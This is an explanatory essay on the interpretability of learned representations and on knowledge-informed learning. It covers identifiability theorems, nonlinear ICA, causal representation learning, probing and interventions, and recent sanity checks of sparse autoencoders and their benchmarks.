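# Modular, meaningful representations and the use of knowledge in place of training data

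## What do the two questions ask, and what would count as a yes?

A computer can represent what it needs for a task in two different forms. In a knowledge-based system, people write down symbols and rules. For example, a programmer might define a symbol for a red traffic light and add a rule that a car approaching a red light must stop. Anyone can read that rule, change it, or trace a decision back to it. A neural network uses numbers instead, passing its input through layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the multipliers in those layers, called weights, until the outputs fit the training examples. For each input, the layers produce intermediate numbers called activations. A pattern in the activations may track the colour of the light, but nobody designed or named that pattern.

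This contrast raises two questions. Can the internal variables of a learning system have separable parts and definite meanings, so that people can analyse what the system knows and how it reasons? And can people or other machines give a learner knowledge directly, so that it needs fewer examples?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, treats the two questions as one problem. In *Knowledge vs Data*, Russell (2021) argued that AI spent most of its history on systems that reason with knowledge, and that data then displaced knowledge within about a decade. He argued that this shift is why deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, needs vast numbers of examples and generalises poorly. He thinks people's ability to learn from a few examples is connected to how much they already know. Networks have become far more capable since 2021, so the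 claim that they generalise poorly now needs evidence in each case.

Russell's favourite illustration is LIGO, the pair of American detectors that measure ripples in space-time. *Stuart Russell*, a profile from the AI2050 research fellowship programme, gives the argument that a system would have to know physics to invent such a thing, and that it couldn't learn that physics by looking at billions of earlier gravitational-wave observatories, because there were none.

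Russell's proposed remedy is probabilistic programming. A person writes a program that uses random choices to describe how events in the world produce observations, such as how an earthquake occurs somewhere and sends out waves that some stations detect. A general-purpose inference algorithm then infers from the recorded signals which events probably caused them. Russell's own application is monitoring for nuclear tests. Each variable has a meaning because the program defines what it represents. Russell wants to combine this with a theory of agents built from components and with formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. His aim is "well-founded" AI, which he explains in AI2050's *Community Perspective* as a rigorous understanding of how the system works, what knowledge and goals it has, and what it will do.

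People don't have to write modular, meaningful representations entirely by hand. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) predicted a return to "modular, semantically well-defined representations", with deep learning connecting them to raw perception, and added that a system can learn such representations from data. Science is one such representation that people have learned. Russell conceded that his prediction was far from universally shared, and driving, one of his examples, has moved in the other direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) describes a decade-long shift from separate hand-built modules for perception, planning and control to single networks that map camera images to a planned path.

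### A traffic scene from the inside

Models that interpret traffic scenes offer a concrete example of these terms. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) studied six small models that take an image and a question as input and answer in words. The researchers used a driving simulator to render sets of pictures that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian stood ahead or which blinker was lit on a truck.

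The activations that a picture produces are the model's *representation* of the scene. A *concept* is a property that a person can recognise and name, such as "left blinker on". A *feature* is a direction or a single unit in the representation, and it may or may not correspond to a concept. Much current work assumes that it often does. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes this assumption as the linear representation hypothesis, under which a network encodes concepts, such as sentiment and truthfulness, as directions in its activations.

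The experimenters looked for a match by training a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the concept from the representation. The probe computes a score s = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, and a score above zero means "left". Training on labelled pictures sets w and b, and w is a direction in the representation. An *intervention* changes the activations by replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the size of the change. The rest of the network is then run to check whether the answer changes as predicted.

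The two methods can give different results. With the truck five metres away, the blinker probe on InternVL3.5 scored close to perfect, but the model answered the question about the blinker at close to chance. The information had reached the last layer, and the model failed to turn it into the right word. Pushing another model's activations along the blinker direction made it describe a truck with its left blinker lit as having its right blinker lit.

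### Four tests for a meaningful variable

A variable that carries information about a red light may still be useless for understanding the system. To be useful, it has to pass four tests, and passing one guarantees little about the others.

*Is the variable identifiable?* A variable is identifiable when the data, together with stated assumptions, determine it except for harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. Suppose one network stores the redness of the light, r, and its distance, d, in two units, while another stores r + d and r − d. Each pair can be computed from the other by simple arithmetic, so later layers can undo the mixing and the two networks drive identically. Driving data alone therefore cannot be used to tell which pair is the real one.

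*Does the system use it?* Researchers train a probe separately, after the network has finished learning, so the probe's score does not show whether the network's own predictions depend on the property, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*. The probe may have memorised its training labels. Hewitt and Liang check for this by training the same probe on randomised labels and subtracting that score from the real one. Even if the probe has not memorised its labels, the network may not use the property. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on data in which a property did not help with the task, and probes could still learn to predict the property.

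Interventions are much more selective than probes. *Amnesic probing*, a method from Elazar and colleagues, removes a property from the representation and measures how the behaviour changes. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared probes with swaps of activations between inputs, in networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The swaps identified only a few places where the information affected the output.

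Gagvani and colleagues ran both kinds of check on a driving network. They extracted features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features. When they edited a green light to red in the camera image, a small set of features shifted sharply and the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop. They then raised individual features directly, without changing the image. Across edits that added red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, braking moved in the direction expected from the image edit in 61% of interventions, with a correlation of 0.172. Chance would give 50%, and a correlation of that size accounts for about 3% of the variation. They call the effect moderate, but "weak" would be fairer, since many features that respond to a red light have little effect on braking when raised alone.

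*Is the label right?* A feature that rises at red lights might mean "red light", "traffic is stopping" or "brake now", since these go together in ordinary driving. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a biological example. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one could represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a bit of texture, and correlation supports all three readings. In most of the traffic models, the direction for "pedestrian ahead" resembled the direction for "traffic barrel ahead", as one would expect if both reflect a general concept of something being there. The resemblance was much lower in InternVL3.5, and Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that this model encodes the particular object instead. If so, "presence" is the wrong label for that variable, even though a probe reads it very well.

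Philosophers add that a representation must be able to be wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists three conditions: the activations correlate with the property, the model uses that information, and an experimenter can make the model treat an input as having the property when it doesn't by patching in activations from elsewhere. *Representation in large language models* (2025), which discusses a similar list from Harding (2023), objects that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and should not be one of the criteria. The condition is still worth including for labels, because nobody can check the label "red light" unless some scene could count as an error by that variable.

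*Can the part be separated from the rest?* A module does one job, and an engineer can remove, replace or reuse it with little effect elsewhere. Theodoridis and colleagues report that their interventions changed the target concept and left the rest of the description accurate. That is mostly true of their published examples, but in one of them an intervention towards "no person" also turned a stop sign in the description into a yield sign. Their layer-by-layer readings also barely showed where the image-processing part ended and the language part began, although engineers had built these as separate components. This suggests that separate components in a system's design are weak evidence of modules.

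### Where knowledge can enter

*Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) named and surveyed the field that studies the second question. It defines an informed learner as one that uses both data and prior knowledge, where the knowledge exists separately from the data and someone builds it in explicitly. The paper identifies four points where such knowledge can enter the learning process. One of its examples can illustrate all four. In a lake, physics requires deeper water to be at least as dense as the water above it.

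Engineers can add knowledge to the training data by simulating the lake and combining the results with real measurements. They can also build it into the hypothesis class, the set of input-output rules that the learner can end up with. For example, a network that outputs only non-negative steps in density from each depth to the next cannot break the law, whatever its weights. They can put knowledge into the learning algorithm, usually as a penalty for breaking the law. Finally, they can add a check that discards or flags predictions that break the law. This check catches errors but doesn't affect what the learner learns, so it does little to reduce the number of training examples needed.

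The penalty deserves a formula, because it shows where a saving could come from. Training normally looks for the function f that makes its errors on labelled examples small. The informed version minimises

λ₁ · (error on labelled examples) + λ₂ · (complexity of f) + λ₃ · (violation of the known law),

where the λs set how much each term counts. For two depths d₁ < d₂ the violation can be max(0, f(d₁) − f(d₂)), which is zero whenever the predicted densities come in the right order. This term needs no measured density at all, only depths, so the learner gets a training signal where nobody took a measurement. In machine-health monitoring, according to the review *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), researchers choose this route more often than any other.

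Where knowledge enters a learner can matter as much as the knowledge itself. *Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models* (Kang, Kim and Yun, 2026) compares three learners given different amounts of the physics of a generator on a power grid. The first assumed only that some differential equation governs the generator and used a network to find it. The second used the known equation as a penalty. The third ran the known equation itself and learned only its physical constants, and it converged faster and more reliably than the second. But the second could not forecast beyond the time span of its training data, even though it was given more physics than the first, which could. The second had fitted a particular solution over that span, while the first had learned the rule that generates solutions.

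### Fewer examples, or examples from somewhere else

A learner can need less data of one sort because somebody has supplied another sort. For example, Google's engineers and LIGO's scientists developed software to steady the observatory's mirrors. GeekWire reports that it improved the damping of mirror motion 30- to 100-fold in a test on an hour of data. The software learned by trial and error on "dozens of simulated LIGOs". It still needed plenty of practice, but that practice came from a simulator based on known physics instead of from more observatories.

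A method can also need less data because it relies on a system that was already trained on other data. *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors* (2026) uses the outputs of a trained machine-learning model as the starting beliefs of a statistical analysis, with a correction for the model's bias. This lets whoever runs the analysis get more from a small dataset, but the total data used still includes the model's training data.

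*Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks* (2026) combines measurements from one part of a domain with experts' rough statements about which outputs go with which inputs across all of it. On two physics benchmarks, a learner given both predicted more accurately across the full domain than one given only the measurements. Here a few coarse statements stand in for missing data, provided that experts already have them. A claim to have replaced examples should therefore include the accuracy reached, how many fewer examples were needed (the reduction in sample complexity), and the resources required for the simulator, expert or earlier model that made the reduction possible.

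### Why people want a yes, and the case for not bothering

The most obvious reason to want modular, meaningful representations is that somebody who can read a system's variables can investigate why it braked. Mistakes are also easier to correct, since a wrong rule in a separate module can be repaired locally, while retraining a network to fix one fault may disturb other behaviour. Definite meanings also make it possible to state what a proof about the system should establish. Engineers routinely verify chip designs before production, as Russell notes, and they can do so because the design and its specification are in a formal language. The second question, about using knowledge in place of training data, matters because data can be scarce and because a model must respect laws of nature and safety rules however many examples it has seen.

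Richard Sutton made famous the opposing view that general methods plus computation keep beating human knowledge. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) defends specialised systems but accepts this view, saying that builders of a protein-folding system will need to know less about proteins as scale grows. *Ring-Zero* (2026) found that a language model with 104 billion parameters needed a hand-designed reward to learn to structure its reasoning and check its own answers, while a model with a trillion parameters developed the same habits without it. This is good evidence that scale can replace one hint on how to reason, but weaker evidence that it can replace facts of physics, which a learner cannot always recover by practising.

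Goyal and Bengio disagree, arguing that reliable generalisation to unfamiliar conditions requires built-in assumptions that scale does not provide. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) says that both camps have argued mostly by assertion and isolated demonstration. Neither camp can propose a learner without assumptions, because every learning method must favour some rules over others that fit the same data, as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues. They dispute how specific those assumptions should be and whether people should supply them. The argument from scale is also mainly about performance, so it weighs more against a yes to the second question than to the first. A network that drives very well, for example, may still have no variable that an investigator can read after a crash.

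## Can data alone settle what a learned variable stands for?

A learner that looks at pictures of balls receives only pixels. A process it cannot observe produced those pixels from each ball's size and colour. Researchers write this as x = f(z), where x is the observation, z is the list of hidden causes, and f is the mixing function that turns causes into observations. Much work on representations relies on the hope that a network trained on enough x will learn internal variables that match z.

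Training alone cannot guarantee this, because it only ever compares observations. A model of this kind has a distribution for the causes and a function from causes to observations, and together they imply a distribution p(x) over pictures. Training adjusts the model's settings, θ, until that distribution fits the data. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, write down what must hold if a good fit is to reveal the causes as well:

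p_θ(x) = p_θ′(x) for every x ⟹ θ = θ′

Identifiability in its strictest form means that two models producing the same observations must be the same model. In practice, people accept a model that gets the causes right up to order and scale, but not one that mixes causes such as size and colour.

### Two causes and a 45-degree turn

Suppose that size, z₁, and colour, z₂ (a scale from red to blue), are independent and that each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

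a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The variables a and b each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So a and b are also independent standard Gaussians.

We can define a function f′ that first undoes the rotation and then applies f. It draws the same picture from a and b that f draws from z₁ and z₂. The two models produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so ten billion more pictures would not favour either. If a learner settled on a, its variable would rise with both the ball's size and its blueness, and the data would give no reason to reject it.

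When the mixing is linear, meaning f only scales and adds the causes, the obstacle to recovering them is the Gaussian, whose density looks the same from every angle. If the causes are independent and not Gaussian, independent component analysis (ICA), a method that searches for independent sources behind mixed signals, can recover them, as Comon proved in 1994. For example, rotating a uniform distribution over a square by 45 degrees produces a diamond, whose coordinates are not independent.

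This help disappears if f can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that for any two variables x₁ and x₂ there is a function g(x₁, x₂) that is independent of x₁. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) point out the absurd consequence that any observed variable could be taken for one of the hidden causes if independence were the only test.

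### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, carried the rotation over to every distribution of independent causes. Take two or more causes whose joint density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁)·…·p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions F such that F(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every component of F(z) depends on every component of z. The proof builds F in four steps:

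1. Replace each cause by its percentile. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the standard Gaussian value at that percentile. The results are independent standard Gaussians.
3. Rotate them with an orthogonal matrix R that has no zero entries. They are still independent standard Gaussians, but each one now mixes all the causes.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1. The original distribution returns, and the mixing stays.

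By the chain rule, the derivative of the i-th output with respect to the j-th cause is R_ij times nonzero factors, so the output depends on that cause whenever R_ij is nonzero. A method that recovers z perfectly has therefore failed to recover F(z), and the pictures give no reason to prefer z to F(z).

The theorem covers arbitrary models. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but the theorem rules out exploiting it without assumptions about both the model and the data. Khemakhem and colleagues show that dropping the assumption of independent causes doesn't help, because any single fixed distribution over the causes leaves the model unidentifiable.

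This result was awkward in 2019 because researchers in the field were reporting success. Their main tool was the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They added a penalty that pushes those numbers towards independence. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 of these networks, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven sets of simple images. They knew the true factors behind the images, so they could score every run.

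The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the random choices in training, accounted for the rest. In many cases, a run with a bad setting and a lucky seed beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. No score computed without labels reliably identified the good runs. When settings chosen on one data set and metric were reused on another data set and metric, they did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in only 54.9% of trials. Some of these networks may have separated the factors quite well, but researchers could identify them only if they already knew the factors.

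The same experiment also tested whether separating variables lets a network learn a later task from fewer examples. The researchers compared accuracy on the later task after 100 examples with accuracy after 10,000, and better-separated representations did not reliably do better. This is weak evidence against the idea, since the methods did not reliably produce separated representations. The networks were small and the images simple, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the theorem still applies because it holds for networks of any size.

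### What has to be added

The rotation goes unnoticed because the causes have one fixed distribution. Suppose the balls come in batches, and that in the second batch size has variance 4 while colour still has variance 1. The covariance of a and b is half the variance of colour minus half the variance of size, so in the second batch it is −1.5. This makes a and b dependent within that batch, although size and colour are still independent. A learner that has the batch number for each picture can use it to reject a and b.

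Hyvärinen and colleagues turned this idea into a general theory of nonlinear ICA. Their model is x = f(s), where f is smooth and invertible and s₁, …, s_n are the causes. There is also an observed side variable u, such as the batch number, and the causes are independent of one another once u is given:

log p(s | u) = q₁(s₁, u) + … + q_n(s_n, u).

The central condition is that u changes the distributions of the causes in sufficiently varied ways. At any point, the first and second derivatives of each qᵢ with respect to sᵢ form a list of 2n numbers for each value of u. There must be 2n + 1 values of u for which subtracting the first list from each of the others leaves 2n linearly independent lists. Two causes therefore need at least five batches.

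To find the causes, a network learns to tell real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which the experimenter has shuffled u. Its score for a pair must be a sum of terms, each computed from u and one learned variable hᵢ(x). With unlimited data and an invertible h, each hᵢ(x) is then an invertible function of a single true cause. For example, a learned variable for size may use a stretched scale, but it can no longer depend on colour as well.

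This theorem does not apply to batches that differ only in spread, as in the example, because they are too simple. Khemakhem and colleagues cover many such cases, roughly those where something other than the mean changes, and build the side variable into a variational autoencoder.

Ordinary things can serve as u, such as a class label or a caption. In a video, u can be the previous frame or the index of the time segment. With paired views, it is a second recording of the same scene, a case that *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) analyzes.

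Interventions are another source of variation. In causal representation learning, the hidden causes may influence one another, and the learner often gets data from several environments in which someone has changed some of those causes. Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues (2026) apply this to physics in *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning*. They take the ratio of an observation's probability in one environment to its probability in another. The unknown mixing function cancels out, leaving a simple quadratic function of the hidden quantities. If the environments differ in independent ways, r + 2 of them are enough to recover r quantities up to order, scale and shift. The number of quantities need not be known in advance, because it equals the rank of a matrix of derivatives of these ratios.

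Duffy and colleagues tested their method on simulated damped oscillators with two hidden quantities, the spring constant and the damping. They scored recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each learned variable with a true one and averages the strength of the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. The method scored 0.895 on data from the environments and 0.708 on the base distribution. The rotated pair a and b would score 0.707 against size and colour, since each correlates at 1/√2 with both. The lower score is therefore about what complete mixing of two independent causes would give, although distortion or noise could also produce it. They also report that noise in either learned variable spoils the reconstructed trajectory, but noise in a mixed pair would do the same. The method scored above 0.93 on models of magnets, but those scores can't show whether it avoids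 mixing, because each system had only one hidden quantity.

Another approach is to prefer the model with the fewest connections. If size affects only a ball's outline and colour affects only its hue, this preference excludes a and b, which each affect both. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, prove a result of this type for hierarchies of visual concepts, such as a bicycle made up of wheels and a frame, and use it to extract concept graphs from image generators. They have to assume that the true model is the simplest one that explains the data, which the data alone cannot confirm.

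Each of these remedies supplies prior knowledge about how the data was collected or what the world is like. Other kinds of knowledge, such as logical rules, may not be enough. A learner can satisfy every rule it is given and still swap the meanings of its concepts. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

### Networks trained on labels

Most of this theory concerns learning without labels, but many networks are trained on labels to classify. A label is a kind of side variable, so it should help. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves how much. The proof assumes that the probability of each label y depends on the n true variables z through a score w_y·z, which a softmax converts into probabilities. Let n′ be the number of independent directions in z that affect the labels, and let m be the number of dimensions in the network's representation h(z).

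If m is at least n′, every optimal network has a representation that is linear in the true variables, apart from a leftover part that its predictions ignore. The reason is short. A network with enough dimensions can match the true label probabilities exactly, so every optimal one does. The log-odds between labels y and y′ must then agree:

(r_y − r_y′)·h(z) = (w_y − w_y′)·z,

where r_y is the network's own weight vector for label y. With enough pairs of labels, these equations force h to be linear in every direction that the labels depend on.

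This generically fails if m is smaller than n′, because a linear representation must then erase some direction that matters, and a nonlinear one can achieve a lower error. In a simulation with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones at two, four and six dimensions, and both fitted almost perfectly at eight and ten.

A linear relation between h and z does not guarantee that individual units are meaningful. The matrix that relates h to z can be any suitable one, including a 45-degree rotation, so a probe may read size perfectly from the representation even though no single unit stands for size. Zhou and Klindt give two sets of additional conditions that remove this mixing. The first requires exactly as many units as variables, non-negative true variables and activations, and a preference for low activity. Each unit then encodes one variable. When they let the true variables go negative,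 this alignment degraded substantially.

The second condition is sparsity, meaning that at most k of the variables are active at once. Suppose the labels depend on three variables only through two measurements, z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃. If only one variable is ever active, the reading (3, 3) can only mean z₃ = 3. If two may be active, it could also mean z₁ = z₂ = 3. In general, recovery works when no two k-sparse lists of variable values give the same measurements. Sparsity makes up for having fewer dimensions than true variables (m < n), but the theorem still requires m to be at least n′. The abstract's claim of recovery with too few dimensions therefore does not apply to a network that is too small for its labels.

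Zhou and Klindt suggest that this explains why sparse autoencoders succeed. In their simulations, a method that learned the sparse code without labels reached an MCC of about 0.86 when one variable was active, and a notably lower MCC when more were active.

### Which assumptions can anyone check?

These guarantees assume unlimited data, training that finds the best solution, and conditions on variables that nobody observes. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested some of these guarantees on a physical device. Their light tunnel has a coloured lamp, two rotating polarisers, light sensors and a camera. The experimenters set the three colour levels and two polariser angles themselves, so they knew the true causes of every image.

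Gamella and colleagues tried one method from each of three families, and none consistently recovered the causes. The method based on interventions reached an MCC of 0.891 on images from a noise-free simulator but only 0.285 on real images. This is probably because it assumes that the same causes always give the same image, which isn't true when there is flicker and sensor noise. The paired-view method found the colours but missed the polariser angles, even when the second view was an almost direct reading of the angle. A network trained with labels could recover the angles, so the images contained enough information to find them. The method based on time failed on both simulated and real data. Gamella and colleagues could not tell whether the paired-view and time-based methods failed because of wrong assumptions or poor training.

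A device like this can test assumptions about the mixing function, such as whether different causes give different images and whether noise matters. It cannot test assumptions about how the causes influence one another, because the experimenters chose that structure. Researchers can check even less outside the laboratory. They can see whether their environments produce different observations, and they can train several times and compare the results. The intervention method, for example, returned very different causal graphs from five random starts, a warning sign that researchers can notice without knowing the true graph. Agreement between runs would be reassuring but would not prove that the variables are the right ones.

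Zhou and Klindt had to test real networks indirectly, by checking whether units that look interpretable in one system tend to have a match in another. This held for all twelve pairings of four vision networks and more weakly for language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were positive but not statistically significant. Zhou and Klindt concede that whether a true sparse process lies behind real data may be a question that "no amount of data or theory will settle".

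### Problems with the scores

Scoring how well a model recovers the true causes requires knowing them, so most tests use synthetic data. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), for instance, uses a benchmark of 200,000 generated images. The scores can mislead even when the true causes are known.

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the common metrics on representations they had built by hand, so they knew the right verdict in advance. MCC, the most popular metric in the 62 papers they reviewed, gave high scores to several bad representations. It gave 0.83 to pure noise when there were half as many units as samples, because with many units and few samples, some units match the true factors by chance. It gave up to 0.97 to a thoroughly mixed representation when the true factors were strongly correlated, and a perfect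 score to a representation that kept only one factor.

A common alternative, R², measures how well a probe can predict the true factors. It stayed near zero for noise, and correlation did not distort it. But a linear probe can undo a rotation, so the pair a and b gets a perfect R². The noise problem matters most for large models. A few hundred samples of a language model's 4,096-dimensional activations fall well within the range where MCC is unreliable. Joshi and colleagues recommend always reporting the score of a random representation of the same size alongside the real score.

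They also raise a difficulty that a better metric would not remove. In an electric circuit, temperature determines the resistance, which together with the current determines the voltage. All four quantities are real and measurable, but only two can vary independently. A learner that stores only temperature and current has lost no information, and one that stores all four is not wrong either. Which description counts as the true one depends on what someone wants to do with the circuit.

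## Can meaningful variables be read out of an ordinary trained network?

Engineers train most networks only to predict well, so anyone who wants meaningful variables has to look for them after training. A single neuron, which is one number among a layer's activations, is the obvious candidate but usually a poor one, because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction instead of a neuron. This explanation is called the superposition hypothesis. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent the three features "dog", "Tuesday" and "French" as directions 120 degrees apart, (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The first neuron then responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so neither neuron matches a single concept.

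The features can still be read, but only if few are active at once. When only "dog" is active, the dot products of the activations with the three arrows are 1, −½ and −½, and dropping the negative values leaves only "dog". When "dog" and "Tuesday" are both active, each has a dot product of only ½. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and every dot product is 0. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they have room for a great many directions that are nearly perpendicular and interfere much less.

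### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions from the activations alone. For a list of activations h, its encoder computes a longer list of feature activations, the code z, and its decoder rebuilds h from them:

z = σ(W·h + b), ĥ = z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m + b′.

The function σ sets most of the entries of z to zero. Each d_j is a direction, and together they make up the dictionary. Training minimises

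‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|).

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes the code towards few active features. A popular variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries of z. Dictionaries are large. A typical one for the language model Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 features, compared with 2,304 dimensions in each of the model's layers.

This loss does not measure meaning, so features are labelled afterwards, usually by another language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed a common procedure. They gave a model up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model then used that description to guess whether each of 100 other passages activated the feature, as half of them did. The share of correct guesses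 is the feature's interpretability score. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, objects that this score mixes up the clarity of the feature with the quality of its description, since a clear feature with a badly written description also scores poorly.

To test a feature by intervention, researchers edit the feature activations, rebuild the network's activations from them, and let the network continue. In a test called RAVEL, they start from a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language as French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

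Researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terms in small models, and others then scaled the method up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Dictionaries with random parts

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an autoencoder can score highly on these tests without learning a meaningful dictionary. They trained three versions, each with one part fixed at or kept close to its random starting values. The first had fixed random directions. The second had a fixed random encoder, so chance determined which inputs tended to activate which feature. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above.

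The best of these versions came close to full training. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which tests whether a single feature can predict a concept such as a person's profession, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But different versions achieved these scores. The soft-frozen one did so on interpretability and editing, and the one with fixed directions on probing. These are the results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

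| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Fixed directions | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No random version matched full training on everything. In 30 comparisons across layers and models, full training was significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. An edit that changes nothing still averages about 0.5 on the editing score, because it leaves all the other facts alone. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so we can conclude little from the near-ties there.

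The soft-frozen version also has more freedom than its name suggests. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, but a limit of 0.8 still lets it turn until its cosine similarity with that feature is 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues partly addressed this by tightening the limit to 0.95, which lowers the maximum similarity to about 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. The scores therefore depend surprisingly little on where the directions point, so a high score is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own features.

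A test on artificial data supports this more directly. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known feature directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each autoencoder a dictionary of exactly the right size. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the three other designs recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, and almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Yet all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them. TopK did not keep its advantage on real activations, where its versions with random parts were again competitive.

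Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That is fair, because a test that random dictionaries nearly pass cannot show whether trained ones are useful.

### Are the benchmarks good enough to tell?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and found that two of its scores, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, should be abandoned. The first starts with a probe that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the features linked to gender. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained ones. When researchers switched off 500 features at a time,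 both scores fell as training went on.

Sparse probing did much better, and its scores rose with the true quality of the dictionaries. The most reliable version used 113 datasets instead of the usual five. With five, Chanin estimates that the scores of two single runs must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between trained and random dictionaries in the sanity check was 0.03, averaged over three runs, so the test was barely sensitive enough to detect it. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven simply measured reconstruction.

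Some newer measures do distinguish trained sparse autoencoders from untrained ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested measures on vision models, using images that people had labelled. They first looked for a small group of features that were together active on the images with a given label. They then created pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. Of the measures they tried, only these two reliably distinguished trained from untrained autoencoders.

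This is an easier test than the one Korznikov and colleagues used, because they trained every part of their random versions except the frozen one. Using paired images is still an improvement, since it tests a feature's label by changing what the label names. The paired comparisons also showed that larger dictionaries, though they matched the human labels better, responded less reliably to the changed attribute.

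### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If an autoencoder finds the features that a network uses, training it twice should give the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared across seeds. They concluded that the features an autoencoder finds are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features that the model uses.

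*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a less discouraging pattern in 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average, and most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing the stable features, those that almost always reappeared, damaged both the reconstruction and the model's prediction of the next word far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stable features tended to track phrases and broader meanings, while unstable ones often tracked fragments of words or punctuation.

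Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every run, so they were not pure noise, but each run divided that region along different axes. This resembles the rotated pair of variables for a ball's size and colour, where the data determined the plane but not the axes within it.

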